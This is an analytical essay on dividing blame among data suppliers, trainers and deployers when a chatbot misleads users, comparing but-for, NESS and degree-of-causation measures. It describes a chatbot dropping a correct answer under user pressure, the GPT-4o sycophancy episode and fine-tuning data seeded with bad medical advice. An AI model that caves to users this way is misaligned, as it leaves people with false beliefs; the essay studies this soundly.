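# Dividing blame for a deceptive AI output by causal contribution

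## The question, the training pipeline and the simplest test of cause

Many parties help produce an artificial intelligence system's answer. People wrote the texts from which the model learned, and companies collected and filtered those texts. Other models generated practice examples, engineers chose the training method, and a business released the result to the public. When the answer misleads someone, one way to divide the blame is by how much each party contributed. Law and philosophy offer several measures of causal contribution for harms caused by many parties, and computer science offers methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. It is far from clear that any of these can be used to divide the blame in this way.

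Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether antibiotics work against influenza, and it correctly answers that they do not, because influenza is a virus. She replies, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The chatbot then apologizes and says that antibiotics do work. She ends the conversation with a false belief.

The user is invented, but models do behave this way. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) use the term "sycophantic agreement" for a model dropping a correct answer for a wrong one because the user objects. They test for it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answers correctly at first, and with eleven objections of varying force, including hers.

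### Who had a hand in the answer

Most companies keep their training methods private, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole family of language models. Suppose the chatbot runs on Olmo 3 Instruct, the version they tuned for short, direct replies.

Olmo 3's training began with pretraining, which adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it in a huge body of text. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs another 13.6%, and Wikipedia together with Wikibooks only 0.04%. Everyone who wrote these documents is a contributor, though few can have known it, and so are the people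 who built the filters. They started from 252.6 billion crawled documents, removed spam and duplicates until 9.7 billion remained, and then let the training run repeat the pages with the best quality scores up to seven times. A web page's influence therefore depends partly on its author and partly on a scoring program. A shorter round of about 100 billion tokens followed, much of it text written by other language models, including worked reasoning from Google's Gemini.

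Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good answers. In this case there were 2,152,112 prompts, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and ChatGPT. Where the existing answers came from older OpenAI models, the team replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1, so an OpenAI model wrote part of the training data.

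Next came preference training, which uses preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The method here, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred kind of answer more likely relative to the other kind. For about half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, nobody compared the two answers. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small model from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one, on the theory that a model can learn from the gap in quality between them. For most of the other half, as Blank and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models. This stage adds Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to the list of contributors, along with whoever invented the training objective and whoever decided to pair the two Qwen models.

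In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The contributors at this stage are the people who wrote the tasks and the checks.

Deployment adds a company that builds the model into a product, writes its standing instructions and decides whether it should answer medical questions. In the Olmo example, one institute ran nearly all the earlier stages. Commercial chains are often split among more organizations, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a chain in which four companies respectively supply the data, train the base model, fine-tune it and deploy it. The last contributor is the user, who typed the objection.

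Real cases can also have many causes. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which makes everyone who had clicked a very small contributor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a risk may come from the way several suppliers' work interacts rather than from any single decision, and may stay hidden until someone uses the system.

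### Cause, share and blame

People who ask who is responsible for the influenza answer may be asking whether something was a cause of it, how much that cause contributed, or whether anyone deserves blame. These questions can have very different answers. The user's objection was plainly a cause, since the correct answer would have stood without it, and it may have been a large one, but nobody would blame her for being misled.

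In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) treat being a cause as necessary but far from sufficient for moral responsibility. To deserve blame, a contributor must also have had control over what it did, been able to foresee the result, and either breached a duty or fallen below the standard of care that others could expect. Confusing causation with blame creates practical problems. They cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it as an accusation. They worry that such caution can go too far and hinder learning from accidents.

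The size of a contribution does not settle blame either. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, imagine a junior officer who orders soldiers to carry out a wrongful execution while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, stands by in silence. The order and the silence were both needed, and their measures assign each officer half of the causal contribution. Braham and van Hees still hold the senior officer more responsible, because he had the authority to stop the execution. On their view, causal shares can help to divide responsibility only where the parties' conduct was equally culpable, or where responsibility just means causal contribution. That seriously limits the use of causal shares in a pipeline where a blogger, a data vendor and a software company knew very different things.

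Some would object to the very idea of a causal share. They hold that something either is a cause or is not, so one cause can't be more of a cause than another. Porter and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only whether an actor was *a* cause, but anyone who wants to divide blame by causal contribution has to address it.

### What counts as a deceptive output

An AI output can look deceptive even when nothing in the system is aimed at misleading anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips two coins. One decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, chance alone produces a plan to trade and keep quiet.

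For dividing blame by cause, an output is deceptive if it gives a user a false belief that the system's training or information should have prevented. The influenza reply clearly qualifies, since the chatbot had given the right answer one turn earlier. This definition does not depend on the model's intentions. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), an audit method from Microsoft, similarly checks for statements that conflict with a declared body of reference material or go beyond what it supports. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also distinguishes behavioural deception, such as an invented fact or false confidence, from strategic deception, which requires a goal.

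In other cases, it is harder to judge whether the output was deceptive. When Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, the share rated free of deception ranged from 80% to 95% depending on the judge. One judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to flag mild concessions made under pressure from a user, which is close to the behaviour at issue here. People have to agree that a deception happened before they can divide the blame for it. Questions with a known right answer largely avoid this problem.

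Chance also affects a model's output. The model assigns scores to the possible next tokens, and the software often draws among them at random. As Shkolnikov points out, a model that strongly favours the truthful answer will therefore give a false one now and then. This is a reason to measure how often a behaviour occurs over many conversations, as Blank and colleagues do. It also means that we are sometimes dividing a single event among its causes and sometimes the size of an effect, such as a rise in the rate of wrong answers.

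Several of the experiments most directly relevant to causal measures involve no deception. They are useful because researchers can check the true cause, which is rarely possible with a misleading answer outside an experiment.

### The but-for test and the injured jogger

The simplest test of cause, and the usual starting point in law, is the but-for test, under which something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The user's objection meets this test. To apply the same test to the preference pairs, engineers could retrain the model without them and see whether it still gives way.

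Braham and van Hees give a case where the but-for test fails. Three people walking in the woods find an injured jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three lift it and free the jogger. Any two of them could have done it without the third, so by the but-for test nobody caused the rescue, which is absurd. Asking whether any one person's effort was sufficient does not help, because no one could have lifted the trunk alone.

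This is overdetermination, where the causes present were more than enough for the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. It can easily happen with training data. If the claim that antibiotics cure influenza appears on thousands of web pages, deleting one page will hardly alter what a model learns. The author of each page can truthfully say that the model would have picked up the error anyway. If we accepted that as a defence, we would have to conclude that the model learned its error from no one. Most legal theorists favour solving this problem with the NESS test, which looks for smaller groups of causes that would have been enough, such as any two of the three lifters.

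The but-for test can also let in too much. It counts both electricity and the user's parents as causes of the answer, since there would have been no answer without them. Braham and van Hees deal with this by assuming that the relevant events are already known. To assess the part that Smith's driving played in an accident, they ignore the bad temper of Smith's partner at breakfast, even though it made Smith less attentive. Similarly, somebody has to decide which parts of a training pipeline count as contributors before applying any measure of contribution.

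### What a good measure should do

A measure of how much each cause contributed to a deceptive output should identify the causes, give shares that add up, stay stable when contributors merge or split, and be computable for a real model. The cases below test each measure against these four requirements.

Finding the causes means including everyone who played a part and leaving out bystanders. In the scene in the woods, Braham and van Hees also include a child who picks up twigs while the others lift. All three lifters, but not the child, should get credit for the rescue.

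The shares should add up because a ranking could show only that a data vendor contributed more than a web archive, not how much more. Braham and van Hees want a value of 1 for an act that was necessary and sufficient on its own, 0 for an act that was not a cause, and a total of 1 across all the parties. They do not ask the same of moral responsibility, since someone who was only a partial cause may still be fully responsible.

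Stability is hard to achieve because each share depends on how contributors are counted. In another of their examples, three firms each dump a different toxin into a river. Any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish, and each firm is assigned a third of the causal contribution. If Firm 1 takes over Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins, the river receives the same poison as before, but counting by firm now gives Firm 1 and Firm 2 half each. Firm 2's share rises because of a takeover it had no part in. Braham and van Hees correct this by counting acts of dumping instead of firms, which gives Firm 1 two thirds and Firm 2 one third. The correction works only if everybody agrees on what counts as a single act. That is easy with three toxins, but in the Olmo 3 data, Common Crawl can be counted as one contributor or as 3.15 billion documents.

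Cost also limits retraining tests. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors to produce the 32-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3, which they price at $2.75 million. A measure that required a newly trained model for every combination of just ten contributors would need 1,024 models, which at that price would cost about $2.8 billion and take 157 years on one such cluster. Late contributors are much cheaper to test than early ones, because engineers can keep the pretrained model and repeat only what came after it. Pretraining and its follow-up rounds took some 47 of the 56 days, whereas a full set of trial runs for preference training took about 18 hours. Retraining is therefore a feasible way to test the contribution of a supplier of preference pairs, but not that of the author of one web page among billions. Any measure that covers both will have to rely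 on estimates for much of the pipeline.

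## Two data suppliers, each of whom was enough: the NESS test

Suppose a developer buys fine-tuning data for a health chatbot from two companies, Alder and Birch. Each delivery includes 300 examples of wrong medical advice. The developer mixes the deliveries, trains the model on them and releases the chatbot, which begins telling users that antibiotics cure influenza. Later tests show that about 300 such examples are enough to make this model mislead people. The figures are invented, but such thresholds do exist. In one experiment, a random 5% of a bad-advice data set changed a model's behaviour, but 1% did not.

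Alder's lawyer can truthfully argue that the chatbot would have misled users even without Alder's data, because Birch's 300 examples were enough. Birch's lawyer can make the same argument about Alder's data. By the but-for test, then, neither company was a cause, even though both supplied wrong advice. The developer was a cause, because it could have filtered the bad examples out of both deliveries, and then nobody would have been misled.

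The NESS test avoids this result. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a *n*ecessary *e*lement of a *s*ufficient *s*et, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition.

### Where the test comes from

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that the cause of an event is, strictly speaking, the whole set of conditions that produced it. Which condition we call "the" cause depends on our purposes. In 1959 the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré applied this thinking to single events. They held that a condition can be necessary only in the sense that it completes a sufficient set, even if another sufficient set was also present.

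The philosopher John Mackie published a related idea, the INUS condition, in 1965. The name stands for an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of an *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient condition. His example was a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, but it was a necessary part of a combination, including flammable material nearby, that was sufficient to do so. That combination was unnecessary, since lightning or arson might also have burned the house down.

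Mackie's version does not help with Alder and Birch. Braham and van Hees note that his 1965 definition included a clause, which he later dropped, excluding overdetermined outcomes. Wright and Puppe add that he used INUS conditions to describe general causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events. When two causes were each enough, he held that the pair caused the outcome but neither did individually.

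Ingeborg Puppe, a German legal scholar, developed the test independently in 1980. Wright named it NESS in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and refined it in a 1988 article. Few courts know of the test. In 2014 the US Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Paroline v. United States*, where it treated each person who possessed images of a child's abuse as a cause of the harm she suffered from knowing that so many people had them. But in *Burrage v. United States*, decided the same year, it insisted on the but-for test.

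### Applying it to the suppliers

Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak and a strong form of the test. A candidate cause passes the weak form if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and that is sufficient for the outcome, but would not be sufficient without that cause.

The original model, the training run, the lack of a filter and Alder's 300 examples form a set of real conditions that were together enough to produce a chatbot that misleads users. Without Alder's examples, the rest of the set would not have been enough, because the set excludes Birch's data. Alder was therefore a cause. Replacing Alder's examples with Birch's in the set shows that Birch was a cause too.

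Wright and Puppe argue that leaving a fact out of the set, as this argument does with Birch's data, does not deny the fact, and that we still have to check whether the omitted facts stopped the set from working. If Birch had also supplied thousands of corrections that cancelled out the wrong advice, Alder's 300 examples would not have been sufficient.

The strong form requires every element of the set to be necessary, so a set that also contains some harmless cookery examples does not qualify. This requirement doesn't change who is a cause here, since we can always remove the unnecessary elements. It does change how many sufficient sets each contributor belongs to, which matters when someone tries to measure causal contribution by counting those sets.

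Some defenders of the but-for test have tried instead to repair it by describing the outcome in more detail. With only Birch's data, the chatbot would probably have worded its false answers a little differently, so Alder was necessary for those exact answers. But nearly every training document changes the model slightly, so nearly every document would count as a cause. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, make the same point about a shooting. If the outcome is the death in all its detail, a passing pedestrian whose gravity pulled on the bullet is a cause of it.

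Another repair is to remove both deliveries together and see that the deception disappears. But it also disappears if we remove Alder, Birch and a supplier of cookery examples together. Wright and Puppe object that grouping causes like this gives no way to exclude bystanders.

The suppliers' argument may still have some force when a court sets compensation. Wright (2022), in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, defends a limit on damages when the harm would have occurred even if no one had acted wrongfully. Alder could not use this limit if Birch had also acted wrongfully, but might be able to if Birch's examples came from an old textbook that Birch had good reason to trust.

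### From suppliers to single examples

The same reasoning works for individual examples. The training data contains 600 pieces of wrong advice, and any 300 would have been enough. No single example was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, but each one belongs to many sets of exactly 300 that would fall short without it. There are more than 10^179 such sets, and each example is in half of them. All 600 examples are therefore causes, for the same reason that each of the three people who lifted the tree trunk off the jogger was a cause.

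The NESS test is harder to apply when the deliveries are unequal. Suppose Alder supplied 300 bad examples and Birch 150. Alder's delivery was enough alone and Birch's was not, so Birch's is unnecessary in any set that contains all of Alder's. Wright would still call Birch a cause. He would truthfully describe Alder's contribution as "at least 150 examples" and combine it with Birch's 150 to make a sufficient set. Puppe rejects this because she wants the test applied to each condition as it actually was.

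Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a similar case in which one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. In his view, whether the smaller polluter was a cause depends on what the larger one could have done. If the larger polluter could only have released all 15 units or none, the smaller one was not a cause. If it could have released 4, the smaller one was a cause, because 4 units would have caused injury only in combination with the other 13.

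Training data can be divided into single examples, which favours Wright's answer. Birch's 150 examples and any 150 of Alder's make a sufficient set, so we no longer need to redescribe Alder's delivery. But Birch is then a cause if we count examples and not if we count whole deliveries. Stability under merging and splitting is therefore a problem when we identify the causes, before anyone assigns shares.

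In practice the developer may not know the threshold. Wright treats anything that formed part of the relevant causal process as a cause, even if there was more of it than the process needed. An investigator could then name Birch as a cause without first finding out whether 150 or 300 examples were enough.

### When one supplier's data comes first

Now suppose the developer trains on Alder's file first, instead of shuffling the two files together, and saves a copy of the model, which already misleads users. It then trains on Birch's file, and the behaviour does not change. This is called preemption. Birch's data would have been enough to produce the behaviour, but Alder's data did so first. Intuitively, only Alder was a cause.

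A simple NESS test gives the wrong answer. Birch's 300 examples were in the training data, and we have assumed that a model trained on 300 such examples ends up misleading people. So Birch's examples belong to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without them. Fumerton and Kress raise this objection with a ship that cannot reach port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. A second bridge, further up the river, has also collapsed. The second collapse, together with the ship's position below it, guarantees that the ship will not arrive. The second collapse therefore passes the simple test, although the ship never reached the second bridge.

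Wright (2011), in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*, replied by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency. Causation requires that every condition in the relevant causal law was actually met, not just that the outcome follows from the facts and the laws of nature. A fire that reaches a house after it has burned down does not destroy it, because one condition for destroying it, that it still exists, is not met. Similarly, Birch's data could turn an honest model into a misleading one only if the model was still honest when training on that data began. It was not, so Birch was not a cause.

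This gets the case right, but Fumerton and Kress think it makes the test circular. A falling barometer can be sufficient for a storm, in the sense that the storm follows from the reading and the laws of nature, but it does not cause the storm. To exclude the barometer, Wright has to require causal sufficiency, and then he is using causation to define causation.

That is a serious problem for explaining what causation is, but it matters less for dividing blame, because engineers can find out what each file does by training with and without it. Computer scientists have built definitions of causation on this kind of information, using causal models that list variables and give an equation for how each one depends on the others. Halpern argues that this avoids circularity because the equations describe only what would happen if someone intervened, not what caused what on a particular occasion.

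For the unshuffled training run, let A and B be 1 if Alder and Birch delivered their data. Let TA be 1 if Alder's data turned the model into a misleading one, and TB be 1 if Birch's data did. Let M be 1 if the released model misleads users. The equations are:

- TA = A
- TB = B and not TA
- M = TA or TB

In fact A, B, TA and M were 1, and TB was 0.

The definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl lets us hold some variables fixed and ask whether the outcome then depends on the candidate cause. If we hold TB at its actual value of 0 and change A to 0, M becomes 0, so Alder was a cause. M also depends on B if we suppose that Alder delivered nothing. But the definition also requires that, with Birch's data delivered and Alder's still withheld, the outcome still occur when we return the other variables on the path from Birch to the outcome to their actual values. TB was actually 0, and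 M is 0 when A and TB are both 0, so Birch was not a cause.

The answer depends on including TA and TB in the causal model. With only A, B and M, this case is indistinguishable from the shuffled one, and both suppliers count as causes. Halpern sees this dependence as an advantage, because people who disagree about the cause can argue about which causal model fits the facts. For a developer, the answer may depend on whether somebody saved and tested a copy of the AI model between training on the two files.

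*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) shows that the NESS test can also be stated in causal models by applying it one link at a time. Alder's delivery was sufficient for TA to be 1, and TA was sufficient for M, so an unbroken chain connects Alder to the deception. Birch has no such chain because its delivery did not make TB 1.

However, this version can give the wrong result when a contributor does nothing. Suppose Alder delivers no data and Birch's file alone corrupts the model. Birch's data could do this only because Alder's had not already done it, so Alder's failure to deliver was a necessary element of a sufficient set for TB. Applied link by link, the test therefore counts Alder as a cause of the deception, even though it supplied nothing. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) uses a similar example with two assassins, where the one who does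 not shoot counts as a cause of the death.

Beckers's remedy, the counterfactual NESS definition, adds a condition. A candidate must cause the outcome along some path, and it must have an alternative that would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any part of it. Alder's non-delivery does not count as a cause because its path to the deception runs through TA and TB, and delivery would have caused the deception through TA, which is part of that path. Alder's delivery in the original case does count, because non-delivery would have led to the deception only by way of TB, which was not on the original path.

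Beckers's definition also deals with the common business defence that the customer would have bought the product elsewhere. Suppose Birch was a reserve supplier and would have delivered only if Alder had not. Alder fails the but-for test but is still a cause under the definition, because without Alder the deception would have come about by a different route.

The Halpern-Pearl and counterfactual NESS definitions do not always agree. In one example, Alder prepares a file of bad advice for a developer, who never uses it. A rival then releases a misleading chatbot trained on other data, but only because the first developer released nothing. By Beckers's analysis of a case with the same structure, Alder's unused file is a cause under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition. It is not a cause under the counterfactual NESS definition, which seems the better choice for training data because investigators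 will find many files that nobody used.

Under all these definitions, whether Birch was a cause depends on whether the developer shuffled the files. Birch did not control this and may find it hard to accept as relevant. In real training, the behaviour might also have faded without Birch's file, in which case Birch helped to keep it going and was a cause of the answers users received.

### When nothing is guaranteed

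The example so far assumes that 300 bad examples are always enough, but training depends partly on chance. A number called the random seed sets, among other things, the order of the training examples, and different seeds can produce somewhat different models from the same data. The finished model also generates its words partly at random.

Fumerton and Kress argue that the NESS test cannot handle this, because it requires a set of conditions that guarantees the outcome. They imagine a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years. It happens to go off after five minutes and destroys a house. Nothing made that certain, so planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient set, yet it was obviously a cause of the damage. The but-for test does not always help either, because if a neighbour had planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes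 later, the house would have been destroyed anyway.

Halpern gets around this by putting the chance events into the background conditions and treating everything else as fixed. That is possible for training because engineers can record the seed. But with one seed, only Alder's examples might have been enough alone, and with another, only Birch's. Responsibility would then depend on a number that nobody chose for its effect. Removing one supplier's data also changes the order of the remaining examples, so using the same seed again does not exactly repeat the original run.

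Puppe would count a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of an outcome that then occurred. Wright objects that this would make anything that increased the risk a cause of the actual harm. An example from the philosopher David Lewis, which Braham and van Hees cite, supports Wright's objection. Someone plants unreliable bombs on two aeroplanes, and only one bomb explodes. The other bomb made a headline about an airline disaster more likely, but it did not cause the headline.

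The most workable option is to ask what was sufficient for a raised rate of false answers, rather than for one false answer. We might require that, in at least 95 of 100 training runs with different seeds, the model misleads users in at least 20% of test conversations. Engineers could then measure sufficiency, though doing so would take many training runs.

It also makes the result depend on which threshold we choose, even when the data stay the same. Suppose 300 bad examples produce a rate of 20% and 320 produce 21%, and a third company, Cedar, supplied 20 of them. If the outcome is a rate of at least 20%, Alder's or Birch's delivery is enough by itself, and Cedar's is not needed with either. If the outcome is a rate of at least 21%, Alder's and Cedar's deliveries together are enough but Alder's alone is not, so Cedar becomes a cause.

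A more serious problem is that we can no longer say what caused a particular user's false belief. If the model misleads people in 24 of 100 conversations, and would have done so in 2 without the bad data, we can't tell which 2 those are. Wright and Puppe insist that a statistic about a class of cases does not prove causation in any one of them. Where such proof is impossible, some courts presume causation or make defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. Wright and Puppe regard this as second-best justice, but it may be all that the user who believed the claim about antibiotics can get.

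### The developer who did not check

The developer never filtered the data or tested the model before release, and both failures can be elements of the sufficient set. The bad examples were enough to mislead users only because nothing stopped them, and Mill had already counted the absence of a preventing cause among an event's conditions. If a filter or a test would have caught the problem, the developer's failure to use it was a cause alongside the two deliveries.

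It is hard to know where to stop counting omissions as causes. In an example from Fumerton and Kress, a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. The collision also required that nobody else, including Bill Gates, was watching the switchman. By the same reasoning, the chatbot misled people partly because no university audited it and no competitor warned the public. Fumerton and Kress accept this result. They think it was unrealistic to expect a purely factual test to rule out many causes, and that the law has to rule them out by asking who acted wrongfully. The developer's omission stands out because the developer had a duty to check, which is a moral or legal judgement.

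Two omissions can also overlap. Suppose the developer had bought a filter that missed medical errors because of its maker's mistake, and then never switched it on. The developer can say that the filter would have missed the bad examples anyway, and the maker can say that nobody used it. Wright and Puppe hold that only the condition that first made the safeguard's failure certain was a cause. Unlike with Alder and Birch, then, only one of the two is a cause. If nobody could have found the fault in time, the cause was the maker's mistake, but if a trial run would have exposed it, the failure became certain only when the developer decided not to run the filter. Choosing between these answers requires the same sort of speculation about what would have happened that Wright and Puppe criticize in the but-for test.

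### A yes or a no

In the original case, Alder, Birch, the developer and each of the 600 bad examples were all causes, and the NESS test does not rank them. *Actual Causation & Responsibility*, an online guide from Utrecht University, treats causation as a yes-or-no question and responsibility as a matter of degree, on the grounds that a lone polluter bears more causal weight than one of a thousand. Under the NESS test, both polluters are causes, with no difference in degree. If Birch had supplied 900 bad examples and Alder 300, both would still be causes, so a court that wanted Birch to pay more would need a reason other than the NESS test.

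## One large contributor and four small ones: degrees of causation

Suppose a developer unknowingly buys wrong medical advice from five suppliers. Elm, a fine-tuning company, provides 300 bad examples, and four small data vendors provide 100 each. As with Alder and Birch, 300 bad examples are enough to make the chatbot mislead users. Elm's data alone would have been enough, and so would the data from any three of the vendors. The developer trains the chatbot on all five suppliers' data, and it tells people that antibiotics cure influenza.

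Under the NESS test, all five suppliers were causes. Most people would say Elm contributed more than any single vendor, but to divide the blame in proportion we need to know how much more. Braham and van Hees use a case with the same structure to choose between two ways of turning the NESS test into a number. In their version, one committee member can pass a motion alone, any three of the other four can also pass it, and all five vote for it.

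### Counting the combinations

Braham and van Hees accept that being a cause does not come in degrees within a single sufficient set. They imagine five voters who hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. If only the voters with 35 and 20 votes support it, both are necessary, and the one with 35 is no more of a cause than the other. But one contributor may be necessary to more sufficient sets than another. Its share of the causation can then be calculated by counting the sets to which it is necessary and dividing by the total of these counts for all contributors.

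Under the strong form of the NESS test, only minimal sets count, meaning those with no unnecessary members. There are five here: Elm alone, and four groups of three vendors. Elm belongs to one, and each vendor belongs to three. The memberships add up to 1 + (4 × 3) = 13, so Elm's share is 1/13 and each vendor's is 3/13.

A vendor that supplied a third as much bad data as Elm therefore gets three times Elm's share. Braham and van Hees reject this result, because Elm could do alone anything the vendors could do together. The result arises because a contributor that needs no help can belong to only one minimal set. If we add anyone else to Elm, the set has an unnecessary member and no longer counts.

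The weak form also counts sets with unnecessary members, as long as the contributor is critical to the set, meaning that the set would stop being sufficient without it. Elm's delivery and those of two vendors form such a set because Elm is critical, even though the vendors are not. The table lists all the combinations.

| Vendors in the set | Number of such groups | Without Elm | With Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
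| 0 | 1 | not sufficient | sufficient, Elm critical |
| 1 | 4 | not sufficient | sufficient, Elm critical |
| 2 | 6 | not sufficient | sufficient, Elm critical |
| 3 | 4 | sufficient, all three vendors critical | sufficient, nobody critical |
| 4 | 1 | sufficient, nobody critical | sufficient, nobody critical |

Elm is critical in 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets. Each vendor is critical in three sets, because it belongs to three of the four groups of three vendors. The total is 11 + (4 × 3) = 23, so Elm's share is 11/23, or about 48%, and each vendor's is 3/23, or about 13%.

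The weak index also keeps bystanders out, which is the usual argument for the strong form. If a sixth company supplies harmless cookery examples, every set in the table appears twice, once with the cookery data and once without. The other companies' counts double, their shares stay the same, and the cookery company gets zero because it is never critical.

The weak index identifies the causes and gives shares that add up to one, but Elm's share of 11/23 is harder to justify. The index gives every combination equal weight, and nothing about training a chatbot requires this. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the suppliers could have joined, gives Elm 3/5 and each vendor 1/10. Calculating the index also requires knowing which combinations are sufficient. For five suppliers that takes 32 fine-tuning runs, or several times as many to allow for chance, which is feasible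 for a developer. For twenty suppliers it takes more than a million.

### How far each supplier was from making the difference

Another approach is to count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular contributor. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest such number. Anything that was not a cause gets zero.

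Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters decides the result, so each has a degree of 1. This fits the common feeling that a vote matters less in a landslide.

The outcome would depend on Elm if two vendors withdrew, because the remaining two would have only 200 bad examples between them. It would depend on a particular vendor if Elm and one other vendor withdrew, leaving exactly three vendors. In both cases *k* is 2, so all five suppliers have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, even though each vendor supplied only a third as much as Elm.

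Chockler and Halpern saw that size could matter and proposed giving each contributor a weight. A contributor's degree of responsibility is then its weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of the other changes needed. If we weight the suppliers by number of examples, Elm gets 300/(300 + 200) = 3/5 and each vendor gets 100/(100 + 400) = 1/5.

Oddly, the weights make no difference in the example they use to introduce the idea. A porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses under two loads of garbage, one of 900 pounds and one of 100, left by different people. They give each person a degree of 1/2 before weighting. But removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse with no other change, so their definition gives both people a degree of 1, with or without weights.

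These degrees do not add up to 1. The five suppliers' degrees total 5/3 without weights and 7/5 with them, and in the 6–5 election the total is 6. The total also depends on whether we count suppliers or examples. Alder and Birch each have a degree of 1/2, because the other would have to withdraw for either one to matter. Each of their 600 examples has a degree of 1/301, because 300 others would have to be removed for it to matter. The degrees of Alder's 300 examples therefore add up to 300/301, almost twice Alder's degree as a company.

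Preemption raises a different problem. When the developer trains on Alder's file first, Alder is the only cause of the deception. If we hold fixed the fact that Birch's file had no effect, the deception depends on Alder without any other change, so Alder's degree of responsibility is 1. But this asks us to imagine Birch's file failing to corrupt an honest model, when we assumed it would corrupt one. Chockler and Halpern allow us to exclude such unreasonable suppositions. If we exclude this one, Birch would have to withdraw before the deception depended on Alder, so Alder's degree would be 1/2 despite being the only cause.

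For these reasons, the measure's name is misleading, though the measure can still be useful. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they define blame separately, taking into account what a person knew. Braham and van Hees object that the measure gives only the extent to which there were other causes, not a contributor's share in causing the outcome.

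### When suppliers merge

The weak index does add up, but it changes when companies merge. In Braham and van Hees's example of the polluted river, each firm's toxin is enough on its own, and a takeover turns three shares of 1/3 into two of 1/2. Each firm is critical only in the set that contains no other firm, so it is critical once, both before and after the takeover. The buyer's second toxin adds nothing to its count.

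In that case the takeover reduces the combined share of the merging firms from 2/3 to 1/2. With the five suppliers, a merger increases the combined share, although the chatbot is the same in every case. If Elm buys one of the vendors, the enlarged company is critical in seven sets and the three remaining vendors in one each. Elm's share becomes 7/10, up from the 14/23 (61%) that it and the vendor had together, and the other vendors drop from 13% to 10% each. If two vendors merge instead, their combined share rises from 26% to 30%, Elm's rises from 48% to 50%, and the two independent vendors again drop to 10% each.

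Counting acts instead of companies, which gives the two polluters 2/3 and 1/3, also works here. Braham and van Hees calculate the index for each act on a list they call the "inner game form", then add up the shares of each company's acts. If Elm buys a vendor, the vendor's original delivery still counts as a separate act, so Elm's share is 14/23 and each of the other vendors stays at 3/23.

They divide contributions into equal units when the contributions are amounts of the same thing. Suppose one firm dumps two litres of a toxin, another dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish. The total is five half-litre units, all alike, so the firms get 4/5 and 1/5. The five suppliers' data divides into seven units of 100 examples, any three of which are enough. Elm has three units and gets 3/7, and each vendor gets 1/7.

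At this level the strong and weak indices agree because all the units are interchangeable. Each supplier's share is then its share of the bad examples, whatever the threshold. If Birch supplied 900 and Alder 300, their shares are 3/4 and 1/4, with no need to count sufficient sets. The indices add information beyond these proportions only when contributions differ in kind.

Contributions differ in kind along a training pipeline. Suppose one company supplies the data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and a deceptive answer needed all four steps. Each company gets 1/4 of the blame. If one company runs the first three steps, counting by company splits the blame equally between it and the deployer. Counting by step gives it 3/4 and the deployer 1/4, which seems right, since the deployer is doing exactly what it did before.

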